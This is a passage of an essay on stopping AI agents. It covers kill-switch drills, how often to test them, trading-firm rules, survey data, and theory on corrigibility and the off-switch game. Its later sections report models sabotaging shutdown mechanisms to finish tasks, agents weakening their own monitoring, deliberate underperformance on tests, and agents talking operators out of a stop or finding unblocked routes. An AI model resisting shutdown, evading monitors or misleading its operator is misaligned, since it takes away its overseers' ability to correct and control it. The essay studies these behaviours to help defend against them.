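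Cloudflare's *Code Orange* describes the changes that followed. Most configuration changes now spread gradually, and software reverses them if it detects a problem. Gradual rollout makes a faulty change less dangerous, but it would slow an emergency stop. If a stop spread evenly across the shop's traffic over ten minutes, about $6,000 in wrong refunds would go out in the meantime. The shop could spread the stop gradually in a drill, fix whatever breaks, and apply it everywhere at once in an emergency.

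### How often to test

A switch that fails silently stays broken until the next test. Let *r* be the number of silent failures a year and *T* the time between tests in years. Assume that failures are equally likely at any time, that each test finds any failure, and that staff repair it at once. The probability that the switch still works at time *t* after a test is e^(−*rt*). Averaging over the whole interval gives the fraction of time that the switch is broken:

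1 − (1 − e^(−*rT*)) / (*rT*)

When *rT* is small, the result is close to *rT*/2, because a failure occurs on average about halfway between two tests. With one failure every two years, *r* is 0.5 per year. For yearly tests, *rT*/2 gives 25% and the exact formula gives 21%. For monthly tests, both give about 2%.

Suppose the shop has one refund emergency a year. If the switch is broken, staff need two more hours to stop the refunds by other means. That delay costs $144,000, while each drill costs $500.

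| Time between tests | Switch broken | Expected extra loss a year | Cost of drills a year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 21.3% | $30,700 | $500 | $31,200 |
| Three months | 6.0% | $8,600 | $2,000 | $10,600 |
| One month | 2.1% | $3,000 | $6,000 | $9,000 |
| One week | 0.5% | $700 | $26,000 | $26,700 |

The cheapest interval is about √(2*c* / (*r* × *f* × *L*)) years, where *c* is the cost of a drill, *f* the number of emergencies a year and *L* the extra loss when the switch is broken. For the shop, this is 43 days. If a drill cost four times as much, the interval would double.

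Few operators know *r* in advance, but they can estimate it from drills. If 12 monthly drills find two failures, the rate is around two a year, and operators should test more often. Failures tend to follow a new tool, a new name or a change of staff, so operators should test after each of these as well as on a schedule.

The most doubtful assumption is that tests find every failure. If a monthly test detects only 80% of failures, the rest accumulate at a rate of 0.1 a year. After three years, there is a 26% chance that the switch has a fault the tests have missed.

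### A drill, step by step

A drill for the shop's refund switch could go as follows:

1. *Choose the scope.* The organiser picks one switch and writes down what should stop, what should keep working and when to abandon the drill.
2. *Start harmless test tasks.* A copy of the live agent serves members of staff who have placed $1 orders with the shop's own cards. The tasks cover every known route to a refund, including a script, a sub-agent and a scheduled job.
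3. *Introduce a fault.* The organiser gives the test agent the returns policy without its line about returned goods, and notes the time of the first wrong refund.
4. *Trigger the stop.* The manager on duty uses the normal button and their own account. At least one drill a year should take place at night, with the manager at home.
5. *Measure each stage of time to stop.* The alarm log gives the time of noticing, and the dashboard log gives the time of the decision. For propagating and settling, the organiser uses the records of the gateway and the payment service.
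6. *Inspect the tasks in flight.* For each test customer, staff compare the order, the payment and the emails, and check what the agent told the customer.
7. *Restore the service.* Staff turn refunds back on for a few test customers, then for the rest. They confirm that a legitimate refund works and remove the faulty policy and all the test data.

Suppose the alarm sounds four minutes after the first wrong refund and the manager presses the button three minutes later. The last refund goes out 52 minutes after that, from a script using an old token, although the dashboard shows the agent as stopped. In a real incident, those 52 minutes would cost up to $62,400. The shop should fix the token before it pays for a faster alarm.

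A drill can't show how well staff notice a problem if they know exactly when the drill will begin, so the organiser can announce the week but not the hour. Different people should also take turns pressing the button, so that the drill tests each person's access. Before its outages, Cloudflare gave only a handful of people emergency access. It has since built backup ways to log in to 18 key services. After exercises with small teams, more than 200 staff practised its emergency procedures in a single drill on 7 April 2026.

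Cleaning up after a test matters as much as the stop itself. In October 2011 Knight used test data for a weekend disaster-recovery test. One of its trading desks was still using that data to generate live price quotes on Monday morning, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. It responded by adding a test-data check to its list for future drills and tightening the controls on that system. According to the SEC, it did not consider whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders, and the router failed ten months later.

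### The disruption that drills cause

Operators can fairly object that drills harm customers by turning off a working agent to prepare for an emergency that may never come. In American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*, Sultan Meghji, a former chief innovation officer at the FDIC, the US bank-deposit insurer, warns that taking an AI system offline while it is processing payments, with no fallback, is itself an operational incident.

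Drilling on test agents avoids most of the disruption, because only test customers lose service. The shop can also drill on a small share of real traffic. Stopping the whole agent for 15 minutes costs $4,500 in lost service, while stopping it for only 5% of customers costs about $225.

However, smaller drills miss some faults. If one of eight servers has the wrong code, as at Knight, and each monthly drill tests one server chosen at random, there is a 45% chance that six drills will all miss it. An automatic check can catch such faults. Every server reports its software version and the current value of each flag, and an alarm sounds if one server differs from the rest.

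Sumeet Chabria, a consultant and former Bank of America technology executive, told American Banker that "a kill switch you haven't tested in production isn't a control". That standard is too strict for routine drills, but some tests should use the live agent, because a test copy can differ from it in ways that nobody has recorded. A reasonable schedule for the shop would be automatic checks every few minutes, a drill with test customers about every six weeks, and a brief stop of the whole live agent once a year, in the quietest hour. If the shop is afraid to run the yearly test even with everyone ready, it has little reason to expect an unplanned stop to go better.

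### Rules for trading firms

Regulators already require stop controls for trading algorithms. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589*, known as RTS 6, requires a trading firm to have "kill functionality", the ability to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at every exchange it uses. The firm must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client behind each order, so that it can cancel some orders and leave the others.

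Cancelling orders does not stop an algorithm from sending new ones. A separate article covers this by requiring firms to develop and test algorithms so that staff can switch them off in stressed markets. Compliance staff must either have direct access to the kill function or be able at all times to reach someone who does. The EU's markets regulator, ESMA (2017), clarified that firms don't have to connect all their systems to a single button.

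Once a year, a firm must test whether the kill function and its other controls can withstand market stress. The tests use twice the highest volume of messages and of trades from the previous six months, and they must not affect live trading. An agent's operator could also test at twice the peak load, since a runaway agent may slow the systems that staff need to stop it. But a yearly test alone is too infrequent, because by the formula above it would leave a switch that fails every two years broken about a fifth of the time.

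In the United States, the SEC's Rule 15c3-5 requires brokers to have automatic controls that block erroneous orders and orders above preset financial limits. Brokers must review these controls at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify that they comply. The SEC also faulted Knight for giving its technology staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

Knight's chief executive had signed a certificate five months before the failure. The firm's first assessment had mainly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked. It did not cover what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Testing an operator's existing switches won't reveal a missing one, so a drill should start from a possible fault.

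The FCA, the UK regulator, reviewed ten firms under RTS 6 in its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025). All ten had adequate controls on outgoing orders, but some had out-of-date policies or had not recorded who was approved to operate each algorithm. The published findings do not mention tests of the kill function, but the FCA commended firms for trying out algorithms with small, closely watched trades in the live market, which is similar to a drill on a small share of traffic.

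### Guidance for agents

Guidance for agents is much less specific. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires a stop procedure for high-risk systems but sets no schedule for testing it. The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, revised its guidance on models in April 2026 but excluded generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", according to American Banker.

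Hemingway (2026) points out in *Should organisations build their own AI kill switches?* that 16 AI companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below a threshold. News reports in May 2024 said the companies had agreed to build a kill switch, but their promise would not help an operator stop a running agent.

*The AI Security Gap*, from the professional body ISACA, says an organisation should be able to answer quickly who can halt an AI-enabled process, under what conditions and how fast. A drill provides evidence for all three answers.

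### How many companies test

The available surveys suggest that many companies don't test their switches often, but most of the sponsors sell products or services for the problem the surveys describe.

Kiteworks, which sells data-security software, surveyed 459 professionals for its *AI Governance Gap Continues Growing* (2026). Only 21% of organisations had deployed a kill switch for AI, and 23% of those with AI in live use had never run a full test of their process for shutting it down. Kiteworks also states that 79% lack a "tested" kill switch, but that figure is the share that had not deployed one at all. The share without a tested switch could be higher, because some of the 21% may never have tested theirs.

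Campus Technology's *Survey* (2026) reports on a poll of more than 300 IT decision-makers by Keepit, a backup company. In the poll, 94% were confident that their disaster-recovery plans covered AI agents, but only 32% tested those plans monthly. These figures are for recovery plans, not kill switches, and the other 68% would include any company that tests every three months.

Other surveys covered shutdown speed. The consulting and accounting firm EY surveyed 1,754 executives and government officials in 25 countries. Fewer than half of the chief executives said their organisation could shut down an agent immediately, according to International Business Times' *AI Agents Can Do Many Things, But Who's In Control?* (2026). ISACA asked 681 European professionals how long their employer would need to halt an AI system in a security emergency. According to SecurityBrief UK's *European firms lack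 AI shutdown plans, survey finds* (2026), 59% didn't know, and 21% said half an hour or less. ISACA sells training and certificates in this field, but its result is still among the more informative ones, because people who have never timed a stop would be expected to answer "don't know".

American Banker's headline, that 72% of banks lack kill switches and failure reporting, overstates its source. Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance software to banks, asked 230 US bankers which area of AI risk their bank was least prepared for. Of these, 34% chose kill-switch procedures and another 38% chose reporting AI failures to regulators. A banker could choose kill switches even if the bank had one that worked, and a banker whose bank had no switch could choose failure reporting instead.

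## Operational kill switches and the theoretical shutdown problem

A drill tests a switch on an agent that does nothing to avoid being stopped. Theorists have long worked on a harder case, in which the agent can foresee being stopped and its goal gives it a reason to prevent that. They study which outcomes the agent's choices favour, while operators focus on what the agent can reach. Lee and colleagues point out that in industry, the ability to halt a process is a property of its surroundings, not of the process itself. Theorists are trying to make it a property of the agent.

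### Building the stop into the goal

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an AI system corrigible if it tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to correct it or turn it off. The system must also not deceive or manipulate them, should repair or report broken safety measures, and must pass these traits on to any agents it creates. The paper argues that most goal-directed systems would not behave this way by default, because a system can achieve almost any goal, such as closing support tickets, better if it keeps running.

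The obvious remedy, rewarding the agent for working while its stop button is unpressed and for shutting down once someone presses it, can give the agent a reason to influence whether the button is pressed. Suppose normal work is worth 100 points to the agent, shutting down is worth 60, and there is a 50% chance that someone will press the button. The agent expects 80 points. If it can give up 5 points of work to cut that chance to 10%, it expects 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 60 = 91.5, so it interferes. If shutting down is worth 140 points instead, the agent gains by getting someone to press the button, perhaps by misbehaving.

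Soares and colleagues therefore examine "utility indifference", which adjusts the reward for shutdown so that the agent expects the same score either way. This removes the incentive to pay for a change in the odds, but it creates two other problems:

- *The agent won't spend anything to keep its creations stoppable.* If it writes software to run heavy machinery, it will skip the stop function to save the slightest effort, because the adjustment compensates it for any loss after a shutdown. Operators already meet a simpler version of this problem when sub-agents never receive the stop signal.
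- *The agent may use the button to avoid bad news.* Suppose it gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and none for tails, so that watching the toss is worth 5. If it builds a device that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads. The adjustment then credits the agent with 10 points in both cases.

Adding a penalty for resisting shutdown doesn't solve the problem either, because the agent still gains from finding a form of resistance that the penalty doesn't cover. It also gains from resisting when the task is worth more than the penalty. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) pursues this second point. The legal scholar Perez (2026) summarises its conclusion in *The Law of Stop*: the penalty would have to be infinitely larger than any task reward, so designers must rank obeying a stop above every other objective.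 Even then, the systems around the agent must be able to reach a safe state.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models an agent that tries to do what a human wants but is unsure what that is. The agent can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide whether to switch it off. If the human switches it off, the agent learns that the action was probably bad.

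Suppose a good action is worth +10 and a bad one −20. The table shows the expected value of each choice when the action has a 60% or a 95% chance of being good.

| The agent's choice | 60% likely to be good | 95% likely to be good |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | −2 | 8.5 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a perfect overseer | 6 | 9.5 |
| Defer to an overseer who errs with probability *p* | 6 − 14*p* | 9.5 − 10.5*p* |

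With a perfect overseer, deferring is best in both columns, because the overseer blocks only bad actions. An overseer who makes mistakes blocks some good actions and allows some bad ones. When the agent is only 60% sure, it defers until the overseer's error rate, *p*, reaches about 43%, then switches itself off. When it is 95% sure, it acts without permission once *p* exceeds about 9.5%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not offer the child an off switch.

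In this model, needless stops weaken the agent's reason to accept a switch more than missed faults do. In the 95% case, if the overseer allows half of the bad actions but never blocks a good one, deferring is worth 9.0, which is still better than acting alone. If the overseer catches every bad action but blocks 11% of the good ones, the value of deferring falls to about 8.46, and the agent stops deferring.

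An agent has a stronger reason to defer when it is less certain what the human wants, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that more uncertainty than the evidence warrants also makes it less useful. Their argument for deference assumes that the human's decision is the agent's only source of information about what the human wants. If the agent has another source, it may gain by disabling the switch, learning more and then deciding for itself.

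The result also assumes that programmers have described the agent's uncertainty correctly. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) constructs cases in which an error in the reward function removes the agent's incentive to obey. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that when the human and the AI each know things the other doesn't, giving either of them more information can make the AI defer more or less.

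### Learning from interruptions

An agent that learns by trial and error can learn to avoid being stopped without planning to. *Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Orseau and Armstrong, describes a robot that earns 1 point for carrying in a box from outside and 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors. It rains half the time, and when it does, staff shut the robot down and carry it inside. A trip outside therefore earns 0.5 points on average, less than it earns by sorting, so the robot learns to stay indoors even though its owners want the boxes brought in.

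"Safely Interruptible Agents" proposes treating an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour and having the agent learn as if it would never be interrupted again. Some learning methods, such as Q-learning, already do this. Q-learning estimates an action's value from the best step that could follow it, so a forced shutdown doesn't lower the estimate. Another method, Sarsa, uses the step that actually followed, so it needs a small change.

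Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether every method can be made safe in this way. They mention policy search, a family of methods that developers commonly use to train language models with rewards, as a doubtful case. They also leave open how to handle scheduled interruptions, where an agent should put its tasks in order beforehand. Operators need the same behaviour when they drain an agent before stopping it.

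### Thornley's theorems and the replies

The philosopher Elliott Thornley gave the problem a more general form in 2024. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out Thornley's argument and disputes its implications. Thornley considers an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone or make it more or less likely to be pressed. The agent has consistent preferences and plans ahead. It cares about what happens afterwards but not about whether it tampered with the button.

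Under these conditions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if the button stays unpressed will reliably try to prevent a press, and one with the opposite preference will try to cause one. Perez notes that Thornley's work implies that qualities that make an agent useful, such as patience and the ability to discriminate between options, can strengthen its incentive to manipulate the button.

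Thorstad's main reply is that the theorem describes an agent that nobody has yet asked to stop. A dog may prefer to eat something disgusting and still drop it when told to. Likewise, a shutdown request gives an agent evidence that continuing may do harm, and an agent that cares about people's wishes will mind defying it. Thornley argues that it is hard to train agents that always do what people want. Thorstad answers that this difficulty is far from showing that such agents would cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning.

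That answer concerns threats to humanity's survival, and Thorstad expects critics to accept that some agents will resist shutdown in lesser situations. An agent could care enough about people to avoid a catastrophe and still put finishing a task ahead of a manager's order to shut down. The answer is therefore weaker for the ordinary faults that operators deal with.

According to other theorems, most possible goals favour avoiding shutdown. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that what holds for most variations of an agent's values is little help in predicting how a particular agent will behave.

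One proposal for avoiding Thornley's result is an agent that has preferences only between runs of the same length. It prefers a good ten-minute run to a bad one but has no preference between ten minutes and twenty, so it has no reason to prolong its run. Thorstad reports that Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents to behave almost exactly this way in small simulated grids. But such an agent chooses each length equally often, even when a longer run would achieve much more. If a short run is worth 1 point and a long one 100, the agent averages 50.5 points.

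*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024), by the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson, proposes an agent whose final goal is to be shut down. If it learned to escape its operators' control, it would switch itself off instead of harming anyone. The main objection, from Soares and colleagues' work, is that an agent that can't reach its own switch may manipulate people into pressing it. At the shop, it could issue wrong refunds until the manager shut it down.

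### Ignoring a stop and resisting one

An agent that keeps working after a stop order may have overlooked the order or put the task first, as agents in the Recuse tests apparently did. It has resisted only if it acted to avoid the stop, for example by tampering with the switch or misleading the person who holds it. A block at the gateway works against an agent that overlooks or refuses an order, but it works against a resisting agent only if the agent can't get around the block.

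In laboratory tests by Schlatter and colleagues, some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task, even after being told to allow the shutdown.

Researchers disagree about what this shows. Thorstad reports that a Google DeepMind team eliminated the behaviour in three models by telling them exactly how to comply. It also disappeared when the models learned that a more capable system would replace them, which is hard to reconcile with a drive for self-preservation. Thorstad adds that the tasks involved no serious harm and that most of the remaining cases came from one model, Grok 4. Perez, however, stresses that most models resisted shutdown more often when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt, which should carry more weight than a user's message. Confusion may well explain much of the behaviour, but a manager in a hurry can also give a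 confusing order. Whether the cause is confusion or self-preservation, it is unsafe to give the agent access to the switch.

Newer models mostly stop when asked. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) ran 63,000 tests on seven models, inserting stop requests into recorded software tasks and giving each model a tool to check that a request came from its trusted operator. The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on one set of benchmark tasks, 3.6% on another and 1.4% on recordings of real developers' sessions. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 failed in at most 0.3% of tests on each of the three, while the open model Qwen 3.8 27B failed in 11.7% on one. Some models confirmed that a request was genuine and still continued, citing unfinished work.

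In separate runs without the checking tool, Fable 5's rate on the second benchmark rose from 0% to 23%. Some of the increase may have been sensible caution, because an unsigned order could come from an attacker. When the researchers hid stop orders in files that the models read during a task, Fable 5 stopped for one of 32, while Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26. Operators that send stop requests to their agents should therefore sign them and give the agents a way to check the signatures.

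Models may behave better when they recognise a test, and other models serving as judges easily recognised the benchmark tasks as tests. The judges found the developers' sessions about as realistic as actual use, and four of the seven models tested complied every time in those sessions. However, Biyani and colleagues tested only how agents respond to a request once it arrives. An agent that persuaded its operator never to send one would get a perfect score. The low rates are good evidence against widespread refusal, but they don't settle the dispute about resistance.

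### Does outside enforcement make the theory unnecessary?

An engineer could argue that an agent's goals don't matter as long as four things are true:

1. Every route from the agent to a side effect passes through a control that can block it.
2. The agent cannot alter that control.
3. The operator notices a fault in time.
4. The operator is willing to press the button.

If all four hold, the operator can stop the agent regardless of its goals. The disagreement is over whether they hold now and will still hold as agents become more capable.

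The best reason for confidence in kill switches is Perez's point that conventional software carries out a model's output, so an operator can shut that software off whatever the model produces.

The difficulty is finding every such program (complete mediation). Suppose there are ten routes to a refund and the shop has blocked nine. If an accidental fault is equally likely to use any of them, the shop stops it 90% of the time, but an agent that looks for the open route may get through every time. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face apparently weren't trying to avoid a shutdown, but they searched for open routes and found them. People are also a route, because if the agent convinces a clerk that a refund is due, the clerk issues it with their own credentials.

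**Protecting the switch.** Separate credentials can keep an ordinary agent away from its own switch, but a switch that runs on software can still be attacked. In 2017 investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware, later named Triton, that attackers had built to reprogram the controllers meant to bring the plant to a safe state. According to Perez, they discovered it only because it accidentally shut the plant down. Triton is evidence that switches are vulnerable, but because people wrote it, it doesn't show what agents will do. However, OpenAI's agents have already weakened their own monitoring while following routine instructions.

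Monitoring can give some warning. Perez cites a study in which a simple monitor detected 94.7% of violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. At five seconds per step, that is about 18 seconds, enough for an automatic block but not for a manager who needs 15 minutes to decide.

Theorists worry that a more capable agent would misbehave only where it expected nobody to notice. A fall in incidents could then mean either that agents had become safer or that their faults had become harder to see, which makes the concern difficult to test. It has some support from experiments showing that models can deliberately underperform on tests of their abilities.

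**Being willing to stop.** People often leave a working switch unused. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at a station near Boston and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator, and he died ten days later. Similarly, pilots are supposed to abandon an unstable landing approach and go around, but Perez cites a finding that they do so only about 3% of the time.

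Training and publicity may help. The transit authority ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped another person in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes.

An agent could also make its operator less willing to use the switch without tampering with it. With the shop's earlier figures, the manager should stop the agent if the fault is more than 25% likely to be real. Suppose the manager estimates 40% from the refund records, but the agent's plausible explanation lowers that estimate to 20%, so the manager leaves it running. The loss is the same whether the agent was trying to avoid a stop or was mistaken, which is another reason to rely on the payment service's records.

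### Missing plumbing or a growing problem

Many engineers attribute today's failures to gaps in basic infrastructure, such as tokens that stay valid, databases without separate permissions, and alerts that nobody acts on. The public record largely supports them. Perez had two language models classify about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm and found no stop in roughly 80% of the 1,213 retained for analysis. Where a stop was possible but absent, physical and agentic systems mostly lacked the technical means, while legal authority was usually missing for informational and economic harms. The percentages are rough because they rest on models' judgements about incidents that someone chose to report.

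Perez also cites a benchmark of realistic, harmless situations in which resisting shutdown was among the least common kinds of misbehaviour, at about 16%. Some agents are too easy to stop. After a stranger changed their display name to match the owner's, one agent shut itself down, deleted its files and gave the stranger its administrator rights.

Soares and colleagues wrote in 2015 that it is straightforward to make simple agents shut down at the press of a button. They expected trouble only from agents able to consider disabling the shutdown code, manipulating their programmers or building new agents without a button. On this view, the good behaviour of weaker agents is poor evidence about stronger ones. They also thought it unwise to build a system that "wants to resist its creators but cannot", which they compared to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread. A smarter-than-human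 agent might find ways around limits that seem solid to people.

The engineers are right about where an operator should spend its money now, since none of the faults at the shop depends on an agent that tries to avoid being stopped, but the theorists are right that this record can't guarantee how future agents will behave. The chance that an agent escapes a stop is the chance that it tries multiplied by the chance that it succeeds if it tries. If each is 10%, the product is 1%. Better shutdown mechanisms lower the chance of success, but greater capability raises it again unless engineers find and close escape routes faster than agents find them. Training can lower the chance that an agent tries, and the theory helps by identifying incentives that a developer might create by mistake.

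A shop that buys its model from another company has little influence over whether the agent tries to ignore a stop, but it can measure how often the agent does so, because Biyani and colleagues' method works on any recorded task. The shop could insert signed stop requests into old refund conversations, check how often the agent continues, and repeat the test whenever the provider changes the model.
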